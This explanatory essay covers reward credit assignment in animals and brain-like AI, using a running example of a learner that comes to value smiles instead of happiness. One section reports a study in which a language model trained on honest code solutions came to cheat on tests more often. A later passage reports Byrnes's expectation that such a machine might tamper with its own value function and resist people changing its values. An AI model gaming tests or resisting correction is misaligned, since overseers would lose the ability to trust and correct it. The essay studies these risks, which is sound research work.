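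Dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in learning habits and skills, rose when each mouse saw a pattern it relied on, but not when it saw one it ignored. In five one-sided mice, the team stimulated dopamine release there after wrong choices. This changed the animals' later choices only for the pattern they already used, whereas giving them water after wrong choices changed their behavior on every kind of trial.

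Liebana and colleagues conclude that this dopamine signal compares the reward with a prediction based on the visual patterns alone. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which all cues share a single error. If they are right, cues may compete in several separate groups in the brain. "Happiness" might then escape blocking by "smile" if the two concepts fed into different pathways.

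The team also could not reproduce the behavior of the one-sided mice with a network that had only one layer of adjustable weights, the kind of learner the rule describes, but a two-layer network did reproduce it. In a two-layer network, a cue's influence is the product of two weights, and each weight grows faster when the other is large, so a cue that has more influence early on tends to increase its advantage. The four-to-one division between "smile" and "happiness" may therefore be a poor guide to how features compete in deep networks.

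### Fifteen failures to find blocking

In 2016, Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* that 15 experiments on mice and rats had failed to produce blocking reliably, although Kamin had described the effect as "robust, and easily reproducible". These were all the animal experiments on blocking that the senior researcher had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early ones with missing details, which had also failed.

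In Kamin's main comparison, the control rats had no training before they met the light and noise together, so they received fewer shocks overall than the blocking group. Maes and colleagues improved on this design by first training the control animals with a third cue, so that both groups had equal experience of the outcome and only the blocking group already knew one cue in the pair. Fourteen of their experiments adapted published procedures, and the last exactly copied a successful published experiment, with enough animals to detect the effect. The team did not deny that blocking exists, but suspected that journals had published the successful experiments and that the failures had gone unpublished.

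Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, finds most of these failures unsurprising. In ten of the experiments, both cues came from the same sense, such as two sounds. Soto argues that animals tend to process such similar cues as a single combined one. In some models, what an animal knows about the first cue then carries over only partly to the combination, so the outcome is surprising again and the animal keeps learning. In three more experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the test cue, so the blocked animals could not respond much less. Soto attributes the remaining two failures to chance or to the mice finding tones much more salient than lights.

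Combined processing would give a learner less reason to pursue a proxy, such as smiles, alone. If the learner treated "smiling happy person" as one concept, the value would attach to the combination. A forced smile would then inherit only part of that value, but so would an unsmiling happy person.

Maes, Krypotos and colleagues reply in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that many published experiments did find blocking with two cues from the same sense. The models Soto relies on predict a complete absence of blocking only if animals merge the cues completely, and the models don't specify in advance when animals will do so. The animals' behavior also showed little sign of merging. Five of the ten experiments recorded responses during training. Responding dipped when the second cue joined the first in only two of those five, and neither dip was significant.

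Maes and colleagues also estimate that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70 percent chance of detecting an effect of the published size. If that is right, the chance that all ten would miss a real effect is about six in a million. But the estimate assumes that the published effect sizes are accurate. If journals favored large effects, the true effect could be much smaller, and ten failures would be less surprising. Blocking could then still be real, but this would also support the original complaint that the literature makes it look more dependable than it is.

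Whether one cue blocks another may depend partly on how thoroughly the animal has learned about the first. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, found that a light blocked a sound in mice after 200 training trials but not after 80. The mice's responses to the light had already levelled off by 80 trials, so their behavior didn't show that they had more to learn about it. A sound blocked a light after either amount of training. If responses to "smile" had levelled off, an observer might likewise conclude that it had gained all the value when "happiness" could still gain some.

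Soto argues more convincingly that the case for competition never rested on blocking alone. Wagner and colleagues showed in 1968 that an animal learns less about a cue if another cue presented with it predicts the outcome better, even when the animal first meets the two together. Models with a shared error also predicted an odd effect called overexpectation before anyone had observed it. Suppose a learner first meets "smile" and "happiness" separately, and each reaches a value of 1. When they then appear together, the learner predicts 2, receives 1, and lowers both values. In the worked example, "smile" would fall to 0.2 and "happiness" only to 0.8, because "smile" is more salient and so takes more of the correction.

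Experiments with people also raise doubt about cue competition. Schmidt and De Houwer, in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, asked participants to press a key for the color of a word, a shape, or a word inside a shape. Each word and shape usually appeared in one particular color, and participants became faster at responding to the usual colors without being told to learn them. They learned about words and shapes together as well as other participants learned about either one alone, and a cue they already knew did not block learning about a new one. Overshadowing and blocking appeared only when the researchers told people to work out the connections. Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people learn all the connections automatically and then discount the redundant ones by reasoning.

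If this were generally true, Byrnes could not attribute "Finders Keepers" to a simple automatic process in the brain. But the outcome in these experiments was a color, which people had no particular reason to want, so the results may concern the world-model more than the value function. The doubt also applies only to brains and to machines that copy them. A programmed value function that adds up the values of active concepts and corrects them with a shared error will show blocking whether or not rats and people do, because blocking follows from the arithmetic.

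### What other theories imply for a proxy

Theorists disagree about how cues compete. Pearce and Hall (1980), following a distinction by Dickinson and Mackintosh, divide the theories into those in which the outcome becomes less effective at producing learning and those in which the cue becomes harder to learn about. Kamin's idea and the Rescorla-Wagner rule belong to the first group. Attention-based theories usually belong to the second, and they predict different results when a proxy starts to fail.

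Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals pay more attention to the cue that best predicts an outcome and less to the other cues present. A learner like this would pay less and less attention to "happiness" while "smile" predicted every reward, so the salience of "happiness" might fall from 0.1 to 0.02. If smiles later stopped bringing rewards, "happiness" would gain value only a fifth as fast as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts, and the learner would keep its crude values for longer. Pearce and Hall proposed nearly the reverse, that animals stop processing cues once they can predict what follows, and that a surprise revives their attention. In that case, when "smile" stopped predicting reward, the learner would learn faster about every concept active at the time, including the intended concept and any other proxies.

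In Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel's comparator theory, from 1988, cues compete when the animal responds. The animal learns that both cues go with the outcome. When it later meets the blocked cue, that cue reminds it of the companion cue, and it responds only if the blocked cue is the better sign of the outcome. For a value function, this would mean that "happiness" had a substantial value all along and that "smile" was masking it. Removing the value of "smile" would then be enough to reveal the value of "happiness", the intended concept, with no further rewards for happiness.

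Kamin had tried the equivalent experiment in rats. After training them with both cues, he presented the noise without a shock until they no longer feared it, and the light remained blocked. But Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported in 1999 that fear of a blocked cue emerged after a long series of such trials, so Kamin's result does not rule out the theory.

Unlike the learners in these theories, a Bayesian learner tracks how uncertain it is about each value and how those uncertainties are linked. The standard model of such a learner is the Kalman filter. Suppose both values start at 0, the learner's uncertainty, measured as variance, is 0.4 for "smile" and 0.1 for "happiness", and rewards contain no random noise. After a single reward of 1 for a smiling happy person, its best estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the Rescorla-Wagner learner's. But it has also learned that the two values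 must add up to 1. If a forced smile then brings no reward, its estimate for "smile" drops to 0 and its estimate for "happiness" rises to 1, even though no happy person was present. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule would have left "happiness" at 0.2, because it changes the values only of cues that are present.

The same reasoning can lower the value of the intended concept. If the detector is crude and rewards the forced smile, the Bayesian learner raises "smile" to 1 and lowers "happiness" to 0. Psychologists call this backward blocking, because the single cue comes after the pair. Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, looked for it in people who sorted pictures of objects without knowing that some pictures predicted others. After two pictures had together predicted an object, showing one of them without the other before the same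 object weakened people's learned response to the missing picture. An attention-based theory can't easily explain this, because people had no reason to favor either picture while learning about the pair.

The Kalman filter also predicts ordinary forward blocking, which Nazlı and colleagues did not find, so it does not fit these people perfectly either. But if a learner did reason backwards in this way, a designer with an accurate reward function would need far fewer cases of smiling without happiness to shift the value from smiling to happiness.

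## Timing: which thoughts are active when the reward arrives

The examples of cue competition assumed that "smile" and "happiness" were both active when the reward arrived. But a thought may end before the reward arrives, and it can then get credit only if it has left some record behind. Byrnes's first approximation, "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit", doesn't specify how long "right now" lasts.

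Byrnes illustrates the difficulty by imagining that he is walking down the street, thinking about a television show, when somebody punches him in the back. His attention jumps to the punch, and his brain updates its predictions of pain. If the update comes first, his brain links the pain to the show, and he will half expect a sore back whenever he thinks about it. If his attention moves first, his brain can link the pain to something more useful, such as the stranger behind him. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly gets the order right, although it may still link the pain slightly to the show.

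### Keeping a record of recent thoughts

Often the thought that deserves the credit is over before the reward arrives. An eligibility trace deals with this by giving each concept a number that rises when the concept is active and fades afterwards:

e_i ← d · e_i + x_i

At every time step, the learner updates each concept's trace e_i by multiplying it by a decay factor d, between 0 and 1, and adding the concept's present activity x_i. When a prediction error δ occurs, the concept's weight changes by η·δ·e_i. The trace replaces present activity in the Widrow-Hoff rule, so a reward can change the value of a concept that is no longer active.

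Suppose d is 0.9 and a thought was fully active for a single step. If the reward comes five steps later, the thought gets 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of the credit it would have got if the reward had come in that same step. After 20 steps it gets 0.12, and after 44 steps less than 0.01. A thought that stays fully active adds to its trace at every step, and the trace levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so in this version of the rule a lasting thought can get up to ten times the credit of a momentary one. Some versions cap the trace at 1 to prevent this.

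The programmer of an artificial learner has to choose d. If d is low, the learner fails to credit thoughts that led to the reward slowly, but if d is high, it also credits many unrelated thoughts. A trace records how recently and for how long a thought was active, and the thought of the television show would be both recent and long-lasting.

### A window of about two seconds

Evolution has set this timing in animals, and neuroscientists have measured part of the result. Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, used light to separately trigger the release of glutamate, which carries ordinary signals, and dopamine onto neurons. Dendritic spines are the small bumps on which a neuron receives many of its inputs, and a connection generally strengthens as its spine grows. Dopamine made the spines grow only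 if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate.

The team traced this window to a chain of chemical signals inside the neuron's thin branches. Dopamine raises the level of a messenger molecule there, but an enzyme breaks the molecule down so quickly that the next step succeeds only if the timing is right. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues later modeled this chemistry in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (2020). They place the effect in one class of neurons in the striatum, which is part of Byrnes's learning subsystem.

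Unlike the trace in the equation, this one is not strongest at the start. These synapses change if they were active roughly a second before the signal, rather than "right now", which makes Byrnes's example harder to explain. If a teaching signal with this window came half a second after the punch, it would cover the period from 1.5 seconds before the punch to 0.2 seconds after it, most of which was spent watching the television show. The brain would have to delay the signal or learn about pain by another route. Yagishita and colleagues studied dopamine, so their result doesn't rule out either possibility.

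### Credit first spreads and then narrows

A mouse can make many movements within a two-second window. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) studied how a mouse works out which of its movements triggered the dopamine. Mice wearing wireless motion sensors moved freely in an open box. Software sorted each animal's movements into more than 30 types, and the experimenters picked one as the target. Whenever the mouse made that movement, light activated its dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds, releasing about as much dopamine as a taste of sugar does. There was no lever, food or signal for the mouse to notice. The neurons responded to the light in fifteen mice but not in ten control mice.

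After only 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice made the target movement more often. They also made more of the movements that had tended to come just before it, and more of those that resembled it, although the similar movements almost never triggered the light (the software misidentified the target about once in 98,000 stimulations). With further stimulation, most of the extra movements faded and the target came to dominate.

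Transitions between movements became more frequent if they usually happened during the stimulation or up to 1.2 seconds before it, but not if they usually happened after it.

In a second experiment, the mouse had to make two particular movements in order, with any other movements allowed in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned to do this. Mice that naturally left a long gap between the two movements learned more slowly, and they tended to improve suddenly once their typical gap fell below two to four seconds. They first learned about the second movement, which came right before the dopamine. As they made it more often, the first movement increasingly fell within the few seconds before the dopamine, and they then learned about that too. Tang and colleagues caution that a mouse in a bare box has little to do, so the exact times may differ in richer surroundings.

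If concepts behave like movements, an early reward for seeing a smiling person should raise the value of many nearby concepts, perhaps including "laughter", "happiness" and whatever the learner was thinking about a second before. Later rewards would narrow these down. In the experiment, the mice narrowed their movements down to the one that triggered the dopamine, so if a smile detector triggers the reward, the learner should end up valuing "smile".

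### Learning from an illness hours later

Taste aversion seems to break the two-second limit. An animal that eats an unfamiliar food and falls ill hours later will avoid that food from then on, often after a single experience. Byrnes treats this as a special mechanism for tastes, since poisons often take hours to act. Neurons that represent a taste enter a flagged state after they fire, and when nausea arrives, the brain attributes it to the tastes whose neurons are flagged.

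He bases this on *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association in the insular cortex* (Adaikkan and Rosenblum, 2015), which describes two parallel traces of a new taste in rats. The strong trace lasts about three hours, and the weak one lasts up to eight but forms only if the strong one does. The two also depend on different molecules, so even for one taste the record isn't a single fading number like e_i.

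A lasting trace could consist of taste neurons that keep firing until the illness arrives, or that fall silent and fire again when it does. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, distinguished these possibilities by following the same neurons in mice through the meal, the illness and a later test. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, and 30 minutes later the experimenters made them feel ill by injecting lithium chloride or stimulating the hindbrain neurons that signal illness. Two days later the mice avoided the drink if it had been new to them. Mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

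In recordings from the central amygdala, 34 percent of the neurons responded to the new flavor and 11 percent to water. Almost all the neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so the flavor did not stay active in the brain for the half hour before the illness signal. When that signal arrived, it reactivated the flavor neurons and had little effect on the water neurons. The neurons it reactivated most strongly also responded more strongly to the flavor two days later.

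Byrnes's first approximation therefore holds up better than the long delay would suggest. The flavor was active when the illness signal arrived because that signal had reactivated it. Something must still have marked the right neurons during the delay, and acetylcholine is now a candidate. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, found that some of the hindbrain neurons also release it into the central amygdala, both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. Acetylcholine makes amygdala neurons more responsive for long enough to help bridge the delay, and mice learned less well when the team reduced its release.

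It is uncertain whether the reactivation itself causes the learning. When Zimmerman and colleagues destroyed the illness-signaling neurons, the reactivation disappeared and learning weakened, but destroying them also removed much of the signal that the mouse was ill. The mechanism may also be specific to flavors, since rats do not readily associate nausea with sounds. A designer couldn't assume that a brain-like machine would link a reward to a cause hours earlier unless someone had built in that ability.

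### Starting from the reward and looking back

A learner that uses traces marks every thought in case a reward follows. A different kind of learner could wait until something important happened and then search its memory for what came before. This would save a lot of work, because rewards are much rarer than possible causes. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that mice learn this way, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning instead of carrying a prediction error.

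On their account, the animal stores how often a reward has had a given cue before it and compares this with how often the cue occurs anyway. It then works out how likely the cue is to bring a reward by using Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a person is happy in 500 of 1,000 moments and smiles in 50 of those 500, and each smile brings a reward. Both a smile and happiness precede every reward, so P(cue before reward) is 1 for both. But the rule gives "smile" a value of 1 × 0.05/0.05 = 1 and "happiness" a value of 1 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. This kind of learner favors the concept that is rare outside the moments before a reward, which for a smile detector is likely to be "smile".

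Jeong and colleagues ran 11 tests in which the two theories make different predictions, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should have shrunk slightly as the mice got used to the sugar, but the dopamine response grew in every animal, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, mice learned that a sound came three seconds before sugar, and the experimenters then increased the delay to nine seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the sound hardly changed, whereas standard temporal-difference models predict a smaller response when the reward is further away.

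In the most direct test, the mice heard one cue, then a second, and then received sugar. The team suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. In temporal-difference learning, value passes backwards one link at a time, as it did from the fork to the cake box in the earlier example, so the suppression should have stopped the first cue from gaining value. However, all the mice learned about the first cue.

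Defenders of prediction errors can answer some of this. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't exclude every version of temporal-difference learning, because a theorist is free to choose how the animal divides time into situations. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, cite an experiment in which the dopamine response did move gradually back from the reward to the cue. They also argue that licking can change without a change in what the animal has learned. When experimenters give free rewards between trials, mice lick less at a cue even though it predicts reward as reliably as before. In the model they use, the free rewards make the mouse expect more all the time, so the cue is less surprising and releases less dopamine, and dopamine directly affects licking. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly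 fits a simple temporal-difference model in tasks that such a model could solve, and departs from it in more complicated ones.

Retrospective learning has since gained support from an experiment on forgetting. If a sound stops bringing sugar, a mouse soon stops licking when it hears the sound. But if the sugar returns, the mouse relearns within a few trials, so it can't have lost the original memory. A learner that updates only when rewards occur would also keep the memory, because it wouldn't revise its record of what comes before a reward when a sound goes unrewarded. To erase that record, it would need rewards without the sound.

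Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested this by training mice on two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time. They then stopped rewarding A. One group heard only A during this stage, while another also heard B and still got sugar after it. Neither tone then brought sugar for a while, until the experimenters restored the original rewards. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second took about as long as it had the first time, and 40 percent of its mice never relearned A. When the team suppressed dopamine for five seconds at each reward that followed B, the memory of A survived and the mice relearned it quickly.

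Another group heard A without sugar for five days before going back to hearing B with sugar. These mice were also slow to relearn A. Rewards given more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A had weakened their memory of it. A common rival theory predicts otherwise, because the mice would already have stored A's old meaning under a different context, where later rewards for B should not affect it. The effect that Hennig and colleagues describe could explain why free rewards reduce licking while the rewards continue, but it doesn't obviously explain slow relearning in a later stage.

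This changes what a designer should do about a learner that values smiles. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the remedy is to show the learner forced smiles without rewarding it. In a retrospective learner, this would suppress the interest in smiles but not the memory that rewards come after smiles, so the interest could return after a few more rewards. To remove the memory, the designer would have to reward the learner when people are happy but not smiling, and a reward triggered by a smile detector would not fire then.

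Giving rewards more often would also not speed up learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. If rewards come ten times as often, mice learn a tenth as much from each, and the total learned in an hour stays the same. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, more frequent rewards would increase that total.

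### A model that learned the reasoning along with the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes some of their thoughts visible. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on good answers can also strengthen bad reasons. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and programming problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by cheating, that is, by treating that test's input as a special case.

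The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 percent of the time. They removed every cheating answer, using a second model as a judge and checking the results by hand, which left 146 honest solutions. They then trained the original model on these solutions, including the written reasoning but not the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before, even though it had trained only on honest answers. When the researchers kept the instruction in place during training, cheating went down.

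They favor an explanation based on the model's reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 percent. In some, it considered a special case but then wrote the correct program. Training made all of this text more likely, including the parts that did not contribute to the honest answer. The television show is partly blamed in a similar way.

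Among other OpenAI models, similar data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every case, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on a hidden statistical signature that a model can pick up only from its own output.

The experiment is limited evidence about credit assignment in general because it involved no reward signal or value function. The researchers trained the model to reproduce chosen text, and they trained it on the reasoning as directly as on the answers, so it is unsurprising that the reasoning became more common. The more interesting result is that the reasoning had a stronger effect than the answers, which were all honest. Several readers proposed training on the programs alone to test whether the reasoning was responsible, and the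 researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They also think that removing instructions is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

One reader pointed out that training pushes a network towards whatever change most easily makes the chosen output more likely, and that this change need not strengthen the computation that originally produced the output. A reward for a kind act would then strengthen some way of producing kind acts, but not necessarily the motive behind that particular act.

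### Could a designer use timing to favor "happiness"?

Suppose a designer can't read the learner's thoughts but can decide when the reward arrives. Moods outlast smiles, so delaying the reward might help the learner come to value the person's happiness rather than the smile. By the time the reward comes, the smile has gone and its trace has faded, but the learner may still be thinking that the person is happy.

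We can calculate how much this helps a learner with an eligibility trace. If the saliences are still 0.4 for "smile" and 0.1 for "happiness", d is 0.9, and all values start at 0, then each concept's share of the first reward is proportional to its salience multiplied by its accumulated trace.

| What is active before the first reward | Share for "smile" | Share for "happiness" |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts for one step, with an immediate reward | 80% | 20% |
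| "Happiness" for 20 steps and "smile" for the last two, with an immediate reward | 46% | 54% |
| The same, but the reward comes ten steps later and "happiness" stays active | 22% | 78% |

A modest delay has changed the ratio from four to one against "happiness" to nearly four to one in its favor. If the designer can also make traces decay faster, the effect grows, because less of the smile's trace is left when the reward arrives.

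Unfortunately, the delay favors any thought that stays active for long. "There is a person in the room" and "the training session is running" stay active longer than "happiness" does, and if they were equally salient, they would gain at least as much value. The designer would then have replaced a brief proxy with a lasting one.

The advantage may also disappear with further training. If people are sometimes happy for long periods without smiling, the detector gives no reward, and each missing reward lowers the value the learner assigns to "happiness". Smiles continue to bring rewards reliably, even if late. With enough experience, the learner's predictions will come to reflect what the detector responds to. The advantage would last only if nearly every period of happiness ended in a smile and a reward.

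The delay might not affect a learner that looks back from the reward. When Jeong and colleagues tripled the delay to nine seconds, the dopamine response to the sound hardly changed. They suggest this is because nine seconds was still short compared with the time between trials. And if rewards can reactivate earlier thoughts, as illness reactivated the flavor of grape Kool-Aid, "smile" could be active again when the credit arrives.

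Timing is more promising as a safeguard against valuing a concept that becomes active only after the reward. Byrnes suggests that timing might help weaken a learner's desire for reward itself, though he expects that desire to be hard to avoid completely. The thought "that felt good" normally follows the reward, and in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, whatever followed the dopamine was not reinforced. But a learner that has come to expect rewards will think "this is going to feel good" beforehand, and that thought can receive credit. Timing would therefore protect best early in training and when rewards are hard to predict.

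A designer could also try to change what the learner is thinking when the reward arrives, instead of changing the timing. Azarbal and colleagues did this in every run, whether or not they meant to, because their instruction filled the model's reasoning with thoughts about passing tests. In later work, Azarbal describes using the same method for a better purpose. The model produces its answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, and the researchers then reinforce those answers as if they had come from more permissive instructions. Someone training a brain-like machine could similarly ask it how a person feels, then reward it shortly afterward. The question would probably activate some concept of the person's feelings, but it might also activate "what my questioner wants to hear", and the designer couldn't tell which concept had received the credit.

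### When the learner chooses what to think about

The learner also affects which thoughts are active, and its influence may work against the designer's. Byrnes thinks people can't directly control credit assignment. Someone who is pleased to win a prize may come to credit hard work or lucky underwear without choosing either. But he thinks people have some indirect control, just as they can't cry at will but can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. A person who hates something and wants to like it might succeed by thinking the right thoughts at the right moments. Byrnes sees everyday motivated reasoning as a related phenomenon.

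A learner could protect its existing values even without planning to. Byrnes believes that brains hold on to the thoughts they value. If a learner does the same and already values smiles, it will tend to keep thinking about them, so "smile" is more likely to be active when an unexpected reward arrives, whatever caused the reward.

The same habit can weaken the correction a thought receives when an expected reward doesn't come. Suppose that "smile" has a value of 0.8, the learner sees a forced smile, and no reward is coming. If its mind goes blank, its value estimate drops from 0.8 to 0, and the full error of −0.8 applies to "smile". If it turns instead to another thought worth 0.8, the estimate doesn't change and there is no error yet. When the error occurs ten steps later, it applies mainly to the new thought. The trace of "smile" has faded to 0.35 by then, so "smile" receives only about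 a third of the correction it would have otherwise.

A machine might go much further than a person can. Byrnes points out that it might be able to break into its own value function and change the settings directly. He also expects that a machine that cares about the future would want to stop people from changing its values, since it could foresee that its present goals would suffer. It would then have a reason to interfere with credit assignment, and one of the less conspicuous ways would be to choose what it thinks about whenever a reward is due.

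## Built-in limits on which concepts can receive credit

In the learning rules described so far, any concept that is active at the right time can gain value from any kind of reward. Animals are more selective. A newborn rat's brain already connects some kinds of cue with a given outcome more easily than other kinds, and the genome can produce this bias without specifying any learned concept.

### Tastes for illness, sights and sounds for pain

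The psychologist John Garcia came across this selectivity while studying low doses of radiation. His rats seemed mostly unaffected, but they drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water bottles were plastic, than in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia suspected the plastic was flavoring the water. When he added saccharin to give it a stronger taste, the rats drank much less. They had learned to avoid a harmless taste because the radiation had made them ill.

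In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats saccharin-flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. Some of the rats then became ill from radiation or an injection of lithium, while others received a shock to the feet. When the experimenters tested the cues separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Garcia and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets and found that shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid a particular taste.

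Differences in salience can't explain this. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learning rate for a cue is α_i·β, where α_i depends only on the cue and β only on the outcome. If shocked rats learn more about the light and noise than about the taste, the light and noise must have the larger α. But then rats that fall ill should also learn more about the light and noise. To fit the results, the rule needs a separate learning rate for each pairing of a cue with an outcome. Psychologists call this dependence on the pairing selective association.

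Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the original experiment had no control groups. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested in 1976 that shock might simply make rats temporarily more sensitive to lights and noises, and that illness might make them more sensitive to tastes. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon wear off. They then gave each rat a single training trial with either a light or a taste, followed by either shock or illness. A day later, each rat received the other unpleasant experience without the cue, so all had been both shocked and ill before the test four days later. Rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before illness. The other two pairings produced no sign of learning. Each rat had received only one cue, so the taste could not have overshadowed the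 light.

Adult rats might have learned from past meals and injuries to link taste with illness and light with shock. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested one-day-old pups, using a cardboard floor instead of the light because the pups' eyes and ears were still closed. After illness, the pups avoided saccharin but not cardboard, and after shock they avoided cardboard but not saccharin. Unlike adults, they did not learn to avoid a taste when illness followed it hours later, so this selectivity and the ability to learn across long delays can develop separately.

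The evidence comes from few laboratories. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers that test each of two cues with each of two outcomes, five of them from his own group. He also notes that rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock under quite different conditions, so the bias is strong but not absolute.

Byrnes suggests that the bias could come from the wiring of the Thought Assessors, his predictors of innate reactions. The one for nausea may receive input from the part of the cortex that handles taste, but none from the parts that handle sights and sounds, while the one for freezing in fear has the opposite connections. We can write the output of predictor k as

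V_k = Σ w_ik·x_i

where the sum includes only the concepts i that have a connection to that predictor. A light can't gain any weight in the nausea predictor, however often it comes before illness, because it isn't in the sum. The wiring acts like a prior belief, held with complete certainty, that lights never help to predict nausea. Byrnes argues that a good restriction speeds up learning, and that a predictor that makes slightly worse predictions may still be better for the animal as a whole. The experiments in which rats did connect taste with shock suggest that the real restriction is looser than this, or that there is another route around it.

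### Snakes but not flowers

Restricting a predictor to one sense can't explain why animals learn to fear some sights more easily than others. Martin Seligman proposed in 1971 that people have an evolved readiness, or preparedness, to fear things that endangered their ancestors. Phobias of snakes, spiders and heights are common, while phobias of guns and electrical outlets are rare, even though people may be at least as likely to have a frightening experience with a gun or an outlet. The idea is hard to test in people because almost everyone has heard bad things about snakes.

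Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, avoided this problem by using 22 monkeys raised in a laboratory. Such monkeys usually don't fear snakes, but they can learn to by watching another monkey panic. To make the panic identical for snakes and flowers, the experimenters filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then edited the tapes so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting in the same way to either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers.

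Each monkey watched one version over 12 sessions. Before and after, the experimenters placed food behind a toy snake or some flowers and timed how long the monkey took to reach for it. Monkeys that had watched the snake version became slower to reach over the toy snake and showed more signs of fear. Those that had watched the flower version reached over the flowers as quickly as before. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

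The flowers were brightly colored and the snakes were dull, so the monkeys had probably not overlooked the flowers. In earlier work by the same researchers, monkeys learned at about the same speed whether flowers or snakes signaled food, which suggests that the difficulty was specific to fear. The sight of a terrified monkey probably did not simply make the others nervous about snakes, because in the same work only two of 13 observers became afraid of snakes after watching tapes of a monkey panicking at flowers and staying calm near snakes. The evidence is incomplete because Cook and Mineka also tested the monkeys in another apparatus but left out the details, partly because some results fell just short of statistical significance.

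The monkeys were not afraid of snakes at first, so they had inherited a readiness to learn the fear. This could fit Byrnes's account, in which the steering subsystem has its own crude visual system. A circuit there might respond to some reptile-like feature and strengthen learning when another monkey shows fear. But these experiments don't identify the feature, and a toy crocodile would have to have it as well as a toy snake.

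### How a chick learns who its mother is

A newly hatched chick needs to stay close to its mother, but its genome can't specify what that particular hen looks like. The chick learns this through imprinting, in which it follows a conspicuous object, learns the object's features and comes to prefer it to others. As little as 15 minutes of looking can be enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021).

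Chicks start with some preferences. McCabe's review *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) describes how experimenters took a stuffed jungle fowl apart and presented the pieces to chicks that had seen almost nothing before. The head and neck attracted them, and later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. A stuffed duck also attracted chicks, as did a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (2019) reports that a human face and the walking pattern of a cat attract them too. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* that chicks also spontaneously approach things that are red and large, which could help them choose a hen over another chick.

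This describes a mother hen poorly, but a newly hatched chick is much more likely to be near a hen than a polecat. If people change the surroundings, the bird can imprint on something else. Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed him, and chicks in laboratories have imprinted on colored boxes and plastic cylinders.

The innate preference and the learned one seem to depend on different parts of the brain. McCabe reports that damage to one region of the forebrain eliminated chicks' learned preference for an artificial object such as a box, but only weakened the preference of chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl.

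Byrnes uses imprinting to show how a crude detector could train a better one. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an essay he revised in 2025, he imagines a predictor called MOMMY that receives mainly visual input. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, whenever a simple visual circuit in the steering subsystem detects something roughly like a mother, the predictor learns to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. After that, the predictor stops changing. Its output goes to a fixed place in the steering subsystem, which can then reward the gosling for staying near whatever MOMMY scores highly. Reward can therefore depend on a learned concept without the genome having to specify which of the gosling's learned concepts it is.

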